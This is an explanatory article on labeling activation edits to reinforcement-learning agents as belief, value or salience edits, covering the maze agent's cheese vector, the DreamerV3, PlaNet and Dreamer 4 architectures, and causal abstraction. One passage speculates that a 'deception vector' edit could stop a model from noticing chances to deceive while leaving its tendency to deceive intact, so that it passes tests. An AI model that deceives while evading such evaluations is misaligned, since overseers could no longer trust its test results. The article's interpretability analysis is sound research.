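# Using agents with separate world models and reward modules to label activation edits

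## Why it is hard to say what an activation edit changed

An activation edit changes some of the numbers inside a neural network while it is running, but leaves its weights (the settings that training produced) unchanged. Researchers use these edits to steer a network without retraining it. The network often then behaves roughly as they hoped, but it is much harder to establish what the edit changed to produce that behavior.

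The neural networks discussed here are policies. A policy takes an observation, such as the picture on a screen, and returns a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning, a training program improves the policy by trial and error. It gives the agent a numerical reward for achieving something, then adjusts the network's weights so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. Each observation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a set of intermediate numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. The network recomputes its activations at every step, so an experimenter can overwrite one and let the rest of the computation continue from the new value. This is called a one-off edit if it is done at a single step and a clamped edit if it is repeated at every step.

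### Belief, value and salience

Suppose a woman who walks straight home every evening turns off one day toward a bakery. She may have thought the bakery had closed for good until a colleague told her it was open again. She may have known it was open all along but recently acquired a taste for rye bread. Or neither may have happened, and a new neon sign at the corner drew her down the side street before she thought of bread. A neighbor watching from a window would see the same turn in all three cases.

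The corresponding changes to an artificial agent are called belief, value and salience edits. A belief edit changes what the agent represents as true of the world, whether its present state or how it responds to actions, but not how the agent values outcomes. A value edit changes how the agent values outcomes but not how it represents the world. A salience edit draws the agent's behavior toward something without changing the agent's beliefs about it or the value the agent places on it. "Belief" and "value" here refer to the functions of parts of a system, and using the words this way doesn't imply that the system has an inner life.

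The neighbor could learn more by waiting to see what the person does when circumstances change. Someone with a new taste for bread will probably stop at other bakeries too, while someone who has only heard that this one reopened has no new reason to. Someone attracted by the sign will walk straight home when it is switched off. A single redirected walk doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

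### The maze agent

In 2023, the question of what an activation edit had changed came up over a simulated mouse. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained agents to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, keeping the cheese in the upper right of the maze during training (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they put the cheese elsewhere, some of the agents still navigated competently, but toward the upper right corner. The paper's title refers to this kind of failure, in which the skill carries over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

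Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. The agent takes in a 64 × 64 color image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stands still. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching it.

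Mini and colleagues first looked at mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 such mazes. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which is odd because an agent that only weighed the length of the walk against the reward would not use it. Cheese that is nearby in the picture seems to attract the agent more, even when walls make the walk long. However, Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps, and the two are strongly correlated.

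They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the area of the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. They picked out by eye eleven channels whose positive values are located at the cheese and move with it.

In the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) checked what eleven channels in the network represent by running the agent in one maze while overwriting those channels with values recorded in another. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place and the rest of the maze differed. So the channels affect behavior mostly, though evidently not only, through the location of the cheese. The difference was smaller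 when they averaged the shift in action probabilities over every open square, which was 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with it in the same place. Turner, who supervised the project, found this weaker than he would have expected if the channels carried only cheese location.

In the best-known result, Mini and colleagues set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 each time the network ran. The activation was in channel 55, at a position they chose, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

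The edits gave only partial control over the agent. To measure this control, Turner and colleagues took the shortest path to each square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to the moves along it. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting actual cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must contain cheese-related circuitry outside those channels. They also noticed that steering worked less well toward the bottom half of the maze.

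### The cheese vector

Another edit from the same project uses subtraction. Place the agent at its starting square and record the layer's activations twice, once with the cheese in the maze (call these A₁) and once with the cheese removed (A₀). The difference is the "cheese vector":

v = A₁ − A₀

The edit then replaces the layer's activations A with A + αv at every later step, where α sets its strength and direction. With α = −1, the edit subtracts the vector.

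At the starting square the result is trivial, since A₁ − (A₁ − A₀) equals A₀ and the network computes exactly what it would have computed without cheese. Once the agent has moved, the identity no longer holds, and the subtraction is not guaranteed to have a sensible effect. Across 100 mazes, however, it sharply reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent instead, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance would have had this effect. Adding the vector (α = +1) had almost no effect.

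The team first described this as editing the agent's values. But Grietzer, who had done much of the data analysis, suggested that the vector might locally blind the agent to cheese, which would make it an edit to perception and so, in the terms above, a belief edit. Several observations fit this explanation. The vector computed in one maze also worked in a second maze with different walls and the cheese in the same position. It kept working if the cheese had moved by no more than about two tiles, and usually failed beyond that. If the vector had lowered the value of cheese in general, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. The failure of addition also fits. If the network already detects the cheese, strengthening that signal might not change anything, whereas placing a higher value on cheese should have led the agent to it in at least some of the mazes where it preferred the corner.

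Mini and colleagues also compared the edited agent with an unedited one placed in the same maze without the cheese. The agents behaved alike in two of the mazes they show, but differently in a third. They concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

However, the transfer result is weaker evidence than it seems. The vector is the difference in activations between two runs whose inputs differ only in the pixels of the cheese, and each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image. Turner and colleagues calculated that, by this layer, cheese in the top-left corner of the screen can influence only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel. The vector is zero everywhere else. A vector made with cheese in one corner therefore can't change the activations for cheese in the opposite corner, whatever those activations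 represent. If the network had computed something like "worth walking to" at the position of the cheese, subtracting that would also have failed to transfer.

The comparison with an empty maze doesn't settle much either, because in a maze with a single piece of cheese, an agent that doesn't register the cheese would probably take the same route as one that places no value on it.

One reader of the post suggested comparing the effect of the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting the difference pixel by pixel at the very first layer just erases the cheese from the picture, which nobody would call a change of values. Subtracting it at layers that are still mostly decoding the picture should have a similar effect. On this view, the layer where the subtraction stops working is where the agent has begun to plan its moves.

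The answer matters outside mazes because Turner and colleagues hoped the method might someday be useful on more capable models. They wondered whether one could "subtract out the deception" from such a model, and answered, "Probably not. But maybe." If a vector for deception worked the way the cheese vector seems to, it could keep the model from noticing an opportunity to deceive while leaving its tendency to deceive in place. The model would then pass every test that used the same kind of opportunity. This is an argument from analogy, and the maze experiments do not show that it would happen.

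### Belief or motivation

A reader made the disagreement explicit in the comments under the post, asking why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader pointed out that if somebody moves the cheese, what should obviously change in the agent is its model of where the cheese is.

Grietzer answered that several channels encode the location of the cheese, and that each seems to act as a perceptual gate to its own computation, which encourages pursuit under slightly different conditions. Some evidence supported this. Clamping an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, but clamping one in channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, and Mini had found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. These differences fit poorly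 with the idea that everything downstream uses a single record of where the cheese is.

Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as one way of retargeting its motivation. By motivation he meant, roughly, whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a region of the maze, where that region moves with the cheese whenever cheese is present. He argued that any motivation must ultimately reduce to operations that are not themselves motivational, so it is unsurprising if one of these operations, examined closely, can seem only to represent where the cheese is.

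The reader accepted the reduction and agreed that changing a belief can redirect an agent, but still objected that belief edits give too little control. If you wanted a clever agent to put the red balls in the blue basket, and could only edit its beliefs, you would have to find a false picture of the world that leads it to do this given its other goals. The reader saw no reliable way to get from the picture to the behavior when the agent makes complicated plans. Editing the parts that can properly be called values, of which a utility function is the standard example, might give that kind of control. Turner agreed that belief edits probably would not, and said he was mainly interested in how training builds motivational circuitry in the first place.

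Turner's usage is consistent, but if any record of the goal's location counts as motivation, the word no longer distinguishes a belief edit from a value edit, which is the distinction the reader was asking about. Grietzer's answer makes a testable claim. It also suggests another reading that neither side named, since a gate that starts a pursuit when cheese appears under the right conditions fits the definition of salience about as well as it fits belief.

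The same problem arises in later work on similar agents. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found channels that push the agent in a particular direction. When the total activation of channel 121 is high, the agent goes up. In mazes like those used in training, up is almost always the way to the cheese when this happens. In other mazes, the agent still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. Setting the channel to zero raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The experiment is consistent with describing the channel either as a mistaken belief that the cheese lies upward or as a bare push upward.

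*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on a game where it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. Given free access to all of them, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. The edit may have changed the agent's preferences, or it may have changed only what the agent represents about the state of play. Activations in this network rise over the course of a game as the agent collects things, so a uniform increase resembles a later stage, when the blue key has already gone. The thesis also warns that the edit may exploit a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to select a target.

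### Would DreamerV3 behave the same way?

A reader commenting on a follow-up post about the maze agent's behavior asked whether the results would replicate with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a world model to predict what happens next, a critic to estimate future reward and an actor to choose actions. The reader suspected that the original network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents, and expected DreamerV3 to find the cheese far more reliably if trained on the same mazes. They were willing to bet at even odds that it would succeed more than 90% of the time, and put the chance of it succeeding more than 99% of the time at 20%.

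A member of the maze team expected less, and said that a rate above 90% would be somewhat surprising and one above 99% very surprising. The team member thought the cheese vector would probably replicate if the network had the same architecture, and that there was a good chance retargeting would too, through other channels. But the team member said it would be "a more substantially different story" if DreamerV3 planned with its world model when choosing an action. The reader replied that it does not, and that the actor takes the world model's latent state, the vector that summarizes the present situation, as its input.

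The reader then named two places to look for a cheese vector, the latent state and the actor. This distinction matters more for labeling edits than the bet does. An edit that relocates the cheese in the latent state can reasonably be called a belief edit because of where it was made, before anyone watches the agent move. The location of an edit somewhere in the middle of the maze network doesn't justify such a label.

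The reader offered a small bounty for the experiment, but no published study appears to have run it. The two closest papers study what world models predict, and neither tests the cheese maze. *RolloutFaith* (2026) audits methods for making lasting changes to the internal state of visual world models, including DreamerV3. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) tests whether a small edit to a world model's hidden state can put it on an intended alternative course that the model's own dynamics then continue. The paper treats this as a stricter test than decodability, which requires only that a fact can be read from the activations. The stricter test is useful for belief edits because a fact that can be read from the activations may not affect what the model goes on to predict.

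An experimenter could train a classifier on edits whose labels are known, then use it on edits whose labels are not. The experimenter would start with a modular agent, which has distinct trained parts for perception, dynamics and reward, and edit chosen parts. Each edit would get a ground-truth label based on where and how it was made. The experimenter would record how each edit changes the agent's behavior across many situations, and train the classifier to recover the label from behavior alone. The next step would be to use the classifier to label edits to an end-to-end policy like the maze agent, a single network trained to map observations to actions, in which no part is assigned to hold beliefs or values.

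No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure. Its last step also depends on edits of the same type affecting the behavior of both kinds of agent in similar ways. If they don't, a classifier could label every edit to the modular agent correctly and still be wrong about channel 55.

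## Choosing an agent whose parts are known

Labeling an edit by its location is easier in an agent with a world model than in the maze agent, because each part of the world-model agent has its own training target, which constrains what that part computes.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit world models. An explicit world model has a separate dynamics function that a program can run forward. A network with an implicit world model captures regularities of its environment in its activations but has no such function. The maze agent has at most an implicit world model. Oh argues for explicit models because a designer can change the reward and keep the dynamics, since how the world works doesn't depend on the task. Labeling an edit by its location, in the world model or the reward module, relies on the same separation of dynamics from reward.

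### The parts of DreamerV3

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including the 16 games of ProcGen, the suite that includes the cheese maze. The code is public and each agent trained on one GPU, so a small research group could repeat the work.

At each time step t the agent receives an input xₜ, which in a maze would be a picture. The world model condenses the situation into two vectors. The vector hₜ carries the history, and zₜ describes the current input in light of that history. Together they form the latent state, sₜ = {hₜ, zₜ}. Six parts of the world model produce it or use it:

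- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Reward head: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continue predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sign ~ means that the program draws the quantity at random from a probability distribution, and a hat marks a prediction.

The sequence model is a recurrent network, so its output at one step is part of its input at the next. It combines the previous latent state with the action aₜ₋₁ that the agent just took, and returns hₜ without using the new picture. The encoder then takes hₜ and the new picture, and returns zₜ. The dynamics predictor predicts zₜ from hₜ alone. If the mouse has just stepped left, a good prediction describes the same maze with the mouse one square to the left.

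The other three parts take the whole latent state. The decoder reconstructs the input, the reward head predicts the reward at this step, and the continue predictor estimates whether the episode will continue. The reward head returns probabilities over a fixed set of bins, and the predicted reward is their weighted average. The outermost bins lie at about plus and minus 485 million, so that one network can handle rewards of any size. These extreme values make the head awkward to edit, because moving one millionth of the probability into the top bin raises the predicted reward by about 485.

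Training draws stretches of recorded experience from memory and adjusts all six parts together to reduce

L = E Σₜ (L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep)

where

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

The prediction loss L_pred is small when the decoder, reward head and continue predictor give high probability to what happened. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats whatever is inside the parentheses as fixed. L_dyn therefore pulls the dynamics predictor toward the encoder's output. L_rep pulls the encoder toward the prediction, at a tenth of the strength, so that the latent state becomes easier to predict. A latent state that carries no information would be the easiest to predict, so to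 prevent that, the floor of 1 switches both losses off once KL falls below 1.

These losses justify the labels. Training compares the decoder's output with pictures and the reward head's output with rewards, so anyone can check why the two parts have different jobs. The separation isn't perfect, because the reward error also adjusts the encoder and sequence model, which may add reward information to the latent state.

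The actor and critic both take the latent state as input:

- Actor: aₜ ~ π(aₜ | sₜ)
- Critic: v(Rₜ | sₜ)

The actor outputs a probability for each action. The critic outputs a distribution over the return Rₜ, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by 0.997 for every step of delay. A reward about 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

Both learn from simulated experience. The program starts from the latent state of a recorded moment and lets the actor choose an action. The sequence model and dynamics predictor then supply the next latent state without any picture, and the reward head and continue predictor annotate it. After repeating this up to a horizon of T = 16, the program works backward to estimate the return at each step:

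R^λₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λR^λₜ₊₁), with R^λ_T = v_T

Here γ is the 0.997 discount and vₜ is the critic's average prediction. The constant λ sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards in the simulation relative to the critic. At the last step, the critic's prediction replaces the rewards that would have followed. Training fits the critic to these estimates and, with less weight, to returns from recorded experience.

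The actor's loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ [sg((R^λₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH[π(aₜ | sₜ)]]

Training makes an action more probable in a given latent state if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less probable if the return was lower. S is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and it keeps large rewards from overwhelming the rest. H is the entropy of the actor's choices, with a small weight of η = 0.0003 to encourage some variety. The reward head influences behavior through this loss by helping to set the returns used to train the actor.

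### What still runs when DreamerV3 acts

After training, DreamerV3 chooses each action in three operations. The sequence model computes hₜ from the previous step, the encoder computes zₜ from hₜ and the picture, and the actor draws an action from π(aₜ | sₜ). Hafner and colleagues write that the agent acts "without lookahead", meaning that it doesn't simulate the future to choose an action.

An edit to the reward head therefore can't change what the agent does. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the head so that it predicts a reward of 1,000 wherever there is cheese. The actor takes only sₜ as input, and no part of sₜ depends on r̂ₜ, so the action probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same at the next step, because hₜ₊₁ depends only on hₜ, zₜ and aₜ. The same argument applies to the critic.

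This follows from the equations and is not an experimental result in the paper. A simple check is to run the agent twice with the same random numbers, overwriting the reward head in one run, and compare the actions. Any difference points to a programming error. The argument holds only for a frozen agent. DreamerV3 normally keeps training while it acts, and an edit left in place during training would alter the simulated returns, which would in turn alter the actor.

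An experimenter who missed this could ruin the classifier described in the previous section. Edits to the reward head would be labeled "value" in the training data, but none would change behavior, so the classifier would learn to identify value edits by their lack of effect.

The dynamics predictor also has no influence at run time. It supplies ẑₜ during simulation, when there is no picture, but the encoder supplies zₜ when the agent acts. Editing the predictor so that the mouse passes through walls in every simulated future would leave the agent's route unchanged. The sequence model runs in both settings. A belief edit that affects DreamerV3's behavior therefore has to change hₜ or zₜ, either directly or through the encoder or sequence model.

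The agent's values affect its behavior through the actor's weights, which were trained with the help of the reward head. But the actor is an ordinary three-layer network, and its loss doesn't specify a role for any one layer, so the ground-truth labels extend only as far as the actor's input. An edit to the second layer might change how the network represents the cheese's position or how strongly it favors going there, which is the same ambiguity as with channel 55 in the maze agent.

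In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used the fact that the actor depends on the world only through the latent state. They trained a modified DreamerV3 to make coffee by fictional recipes in Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. They also added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. They then moved, blocked or removed an object, which made the agent fail at its recipe. The reverse model generated pictures of how the world should have looked for the actor to choose the right action. In a trial with 70 people, those who saw the pictures understood the agent's policy significantly better than those who did not.

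The explanations describe only the state of the world, and Singh and colleagues trained the reverse model without reward data. A generated state could also be the target of a belief edit, where an experimenter writes it into the latent state and checks whether the actor then takes the predicted action. The participants' answers measure what people understood about the agent, so they don't test whether such an edit would work.

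### What Dreamer 4 changes

The next version, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), keeps imagination training but changes nearly everything else. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A tokenizer first learns to compress video frames into short lists of numbers and then stays frozen. The transformer learns to predict the next frame's numbers from earlier frames and actions. It draws on a window of recent frames, 192 in Minecraft (9.6 seconds of play), and has no vector like hₜ to carry the history forward.

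Training then has two more phases. In the first, the researchers add "agent tokens" to the transformer's input. These extra positions carry a task embedding, a vector that specifies one of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular tool. Small networks called heads are attached to the transformer's output at these positions. The policy head learns to imitate human players' actions, and another head learns to predict rewards. In the second phase, the agent practices in simulated futures, which trains the policy head and a new value head while the transformer stays fixed.

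Agent tokens can receive information from every other token, but no other token can receive information from them. Hafner and colleagues imposed this restriction so that the predicted future would depend on the agent's actions and not on its current task. An edit confined to the agent tokens can therefore change the model's predictions about the world only through the agent's actions, which is a guarantee for labeling that DreamerV3 lacks. Such an edit is not necessarily a value edit, because the agent tokens receive information about the whole scene and their activations may include a separate record of where things are.

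The policy head is a separate network, so the reward and value heads do not affect how the agent acts. However, all three heads depend on the task embedding. Replacing one task with another at run time is therefore close to the definition of a value edit, because it can redirect the agent and also changes which outcomes the reward head scores highly.

During evaluation, the tasks come in a fixed order on the way to a diamond, and human players working on a late item usually own the earlier ones already. A late task is therefore evidence about what is in the inventory, and the policy may have learned to use it that way. The policy also began as an imitation of human players, and a penalty during practice keeps it close to that starting point, so some of its behavior may be habit that no reward supports.

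Dreamer 4 also takes far more compute. It has 2 billion parameters, and training used between 256 and 1,024 specialized chips. A study that needs thousands of edits and several retrained agents could more realistically use DreamerV3.

### Agents that score futures when they act

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Dreamer's approach as background planning, because the simulation happens during training. It contrasts Dreamer with PlaNet, the agent from which Dreamer developed, which uses decision-time planning and simulates futures each time it has to choose an action.

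Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, gave PlaNet a world model much like DreamerV3's but no actor and no critic. At every step it infers the latent state and then searches for a good sequence of actions. The search starts from a broad bell-shaped distribution over action sequences and draws a batch of candidates. The world model simulates each candidate, and its score is the sum of predicted rewards:

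score(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ) = Σ r̂(s_τ), summed over the simulated states s_τ

The program fits a new distribution to the highest-scoring candidates, draws new candidates from it, and repeats this several times. The agent takes the first action in the final average sequence, then searches again at the next step.

PlaNet's reward head does affect behavior. If it predicts more reward for states with the mouse at the cheese, action sequences that end there rank higher and the agent goes to the cheese. A value edit has to change how states compare with one another. Adding the same amount to every predicted reward raises every candidate sequence's score equally, because all candidates have the same length, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking either. With the same random draws, PlaNet would choose exactly the same action after either change.

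PlaNet also allows an edit that DreamerV3 does not. The part that predicts the next stochastic state runs during the search but not while the agent infers its present state. Editing that part is a belief edit about dynamics only, because it changes what the agent represents as the consequences of its actions but not its estimate of the current situation.

Decision-time planning requires a lot of computation and limits how far ahead the agent looks. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes online planning as effective but computationally demanding, and PlaNet has to evaluate thousands of action sequences at every step. PlaNet also ignores any reward beyond the end of its simulations, so making distant cheese more valuable would have no effect until the mouse was close enough to reach it within a simulation. In *Dream to Control* (2019), Hafner,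 Lillicrap and colleagues compared PlaNet with the first Dreamer on 20 visual control tasks. Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps, and PlaNet averaged 332.

TD-MPC2 combines the two approaches. It searches at every step, as PlaNet does, but a policy network suggests some of the candidates, and a critic estimates the value of whatever follows the last simulated step. A candidate's score is then roughly

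Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₖ + γᴴ v̂, with k running from 0 to H − 1

An edit to the reward head changes the sum but not the critic's estimate v̂, which still reflects the old reward. An agent edited to value cheese might pursue it when it is a few steps away and ignore it otherwise. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for the result of a salience edit. A clean value edit would have to change the reward head and the critic consistently.

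MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari, searches a tree of possible actions using a learned model. Its value predictions have the same problem, and its latent state adds another. Hafner and colleagues list MuZero among the algorithms that learn only from task signals, such as reward and value, without having to reconstruct the image. Nothing in training then separates facts about the world from their value to the agent, so an edit's location in the latent state isn't enough to label it a belief edit. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues tested the two kinds of signal on 14 tasks by preventing one or the other from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

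Some planners have no reward head and use a goal. The agent in *Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) encodes the goal state into the same latent space as its current state, then searches for actions whose simulated result arrives there. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms, applies this idea to images. It favors actions that bring the predicted embedding, the vector that represents an image, close to the embedding of a goal image:

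minimize ‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − z_goal‖

Overwriting z_goal immediately redirects the agent without changing its representation of the present. The edit must apply only to the stored goal, because the same encoder usually processes the current image too, and an edit inside the encoder could change both. A goal image is also a crude way to specify value, because it specifies a whole scene, including details that shouldn't matter, and can't show that one cheese is twice as valuable as another.

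Agents built on successor features offer finer control. Their designer assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, where φ might record whether the agent has just reached cheese or a key. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that it should expect after taking action a and then following its usual policy. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

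and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Changing w from "cheese 1, key 0" to "cheese 0, key 1" takes effect immediately and is a value edit by construction. However, ψ still assumes that the agent will behave as before after its next action, so the new behavior may be poor at first. And because ψ depends on the policy as well as the dynamics, an edit to ψ has no clear label.

| Agent | State | Dynamics | Reward or goal | Does it affect the action at run time? | Edits with a usable label |
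|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | hₜ and zₜ | Sequence model and dynamics predictor | Reward head and critic | No | Belief, through the latent state |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed frames in the transformer's context | Transformer | Reward and value heads; task embedding | Heads no, task embedding yes | Belief, through the frames; value, through the task embedding, with some doubt |
| PlaNet | Latent state | Transition model | Reward head | Yes | Belief about state or dynamics; value |
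| TD-MPC2 | Embedding, no decoder | Deterministic latent model | Reward head and critic | Yes | Belief, though harder to inspect; value, if both parts change together |
| MuZero | Latent state shaped by the task | Model inside a tree search | Reward and value predictions | Yes | Value, if both predictions change together |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Image embedding | Predictor that takes actions as input | Distance to the goal embedding | Yes | Belief; value, through the stored goal |
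| Successor-feature agent | Network input or latent state | Mixed with the policy in ψ | Weight vector w | Yes | Value, through w |

None of these agents has a part dedicated to salience. The closest is the policy network that proposes actions to the search in TD-MPC2 and MuZero. Biasing its proposals would steer the search toward some actions without changing any predicted outcome or that outcome's score. This fits the definition of a salience edit, but the design is untested.

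PlaNet is the best choice for an experiment that needs clean labels for both beliefs and values. But the final aim is to label edits in end-to-end policies, which generally act without an explicit search. A planner works out a new route on the spot when the reward changes, which a reactive network may be unable to do, so a classifier trained on PlaNet might learn signs of replanning that never appear in the maze agent. DreamerV3's actor is closer to these policies because it maps a latent state directly to an action.

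Each agent has to supply every type of edit. If belief edits came from DreamerV3 and value edits from PlaNet, the classifier could score perfectly just by telling the two agents apart, so it is worth finding a way for value edits to act in DreamerV3. V-JEPA 2-AC and successor-feature agents are more useful as secondary checks of whether value edits made through a goal or a weight vector look like those made through a reward head.

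### WorldModelLens

Making these edits requires overwriting particular activations in a running agent. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library that does this for world models of different designs. Similar tools already existed for language models, but they did not support actions or simulated futures.

Each world model connects to the library through an adapter. The adapter must provide functions to encode an observation, advance the state, create an initial state and draw a sample. It may also declare a decoder, reward head, continue predictor, actor and critic. The DreamerV3 adapter declares all five, PlaNet's declares only the decoder and reward head, and TD-MPC2's declares the reward head, actor and critic. The published list does not include a MuZero adapter.

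The library attaches named hook points to these parts, where the user can record or replace an activation. A component and a time step identify each hook point. The user can apply an edit at one step (a one-off edit) or over a range of steps (a clamped edit), and can limit it to some dimensions of a vector. The library can also run the world model forward from any state to produce an imagined rollout, with the actor, if there is one, choosing the actions. Its intervention replay function reruns a recorded episode with edits in place and measures how the model's predicted future changes.

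Intervention replay works well for checking that a belief edit has changed the predictions it should have changed. It can't test behavior, because that requires the edited agent to act in an environment that responds to it. The library also doesn't change the agent's logic, so if a user overwrites the reward head of a frozen DreamerV3 through its hook point, the actions will stay the same.

Challagundla and colleagues gave a full demonstration on only one model, I-JEPA, which learns to predict missing parts of images. I-JEPA has no actions, reward head, actor or critic, so the demonstration doesn't use the functions that labeled edits to an agent would need most. The researchers compared two measures of which image patches matter to a prediction and found that the measures agreed only weakly. Full-scale work on Dreamer was still in progress when the paper appeared in June 2026.

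The paper describes the library as alpha software, and some adapters reimplement an architecture without loading the original trained weights. An experimenter should therefore confirm that an adapter follows the published equations before trusting any label. Speed is a smaller concern. In provisional measurements on I-JEPA, inactive hook points added about 12% to the time per step, and recording every activation made each step 6.7 times slower.

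For DreamerV3, an experimenter could also insert edits by hand into the public code, between the encoder and the actor. The effect depends on which line is edited. Replacing zₜ before the program passes it to the actor and the sequence model changes both the actor's input and hₜ₊₁, so the altered fact can persist. If only the actor's copy is replaced, the world model keeps the original zₜ, and the actor and the sequence model receive different locations for the cheese.

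## Making edits whose target is known

An experimenter who overwrites zₜ in DreamerV3 knows which numbers changed. The change is a belief edit only if the agent now behaves as if one fact about the maze were different and still values the same outcomes as before. Checking this requires comparing the network with something else, and a natural choice is a much simpler agent whose beliefs and values are separate by definition.

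### What the label means

In the simple agent, a function b estimates the present state from the observations so far, T gives the state that follows each action, and R gives the reward for reaching each state. A fixed rule π* uses these to compute action probabilities, for example by searching for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model like this one accurately summarizes a complicated one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. In a neural network N, the variables are the activations. In the simple agent M, they are the estimated state, the simulated future states, the rewards of those states and the action. A function τ translates the network's activations into values of the simple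 agent's variables, and a function ω translates edits to the network into edits to the simple agent. M is an abstraction of N if

τ(Solve(N_e)) = Solve(M_ω(e))

for every edit e that ω covers. N_e is the network with the edit in place, and Solve returns the values that all the variables take when the model runs.

According to the equation, two routes should give the same answer. An experimenter can edit the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the edit first and run the simple agent with it. Suppose the edit inserts a latent state recorded in a maze with the cheese on the left, and ω translates this as "set the estimated cheese position to left". If both agents then turn left, they agree on this edit.

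The labels follow from what ω(e) changes. Let X be a stated range of later inputs, such as all mazes of a certain size with one piece of cheese and one key, and let π_e(· | x) be the edited network's action probabilities after input x. The edit is a belief edit over X if

π_e(· | x) ≈ π*(· | b′(x), T′, R) for every x in X

where b′ or T′ (or both) differ from the originals and R doesn't. It is a value edit over X if

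π_e(· | x) ≈ π*(· | b(x), T, R′) for every x in X

where only R′ differs. The unedited network must also match the unedited simple agent, or a match after the edit means little.

Real networks will match the simple model only approximately. Geiger and colleagues measure how close the match is by choosing a distance between outcomes, a probability distribution over the edits to test, and a statistic such as the average. Together these give one number to compare with a cutoff. A common special case uses interchange interventions, where the experimenter runs the network on one input and copies some of the activations into its run on another. (Turner and colleagues did this when they overwrote the maze agent's eleven cheese channels with values from a different maze.) The score is the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

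The experimenter has to fix b′, T′ and R′ before watching the agent, because otherwise almost any behavior fits both definitions. If the mouse turns left and then right, one can always suppose that it first believed the cheese was on the left and then believed it was on the right. One can also suppose that its reward function gives 1 for whatever it did and 0 for everything else.

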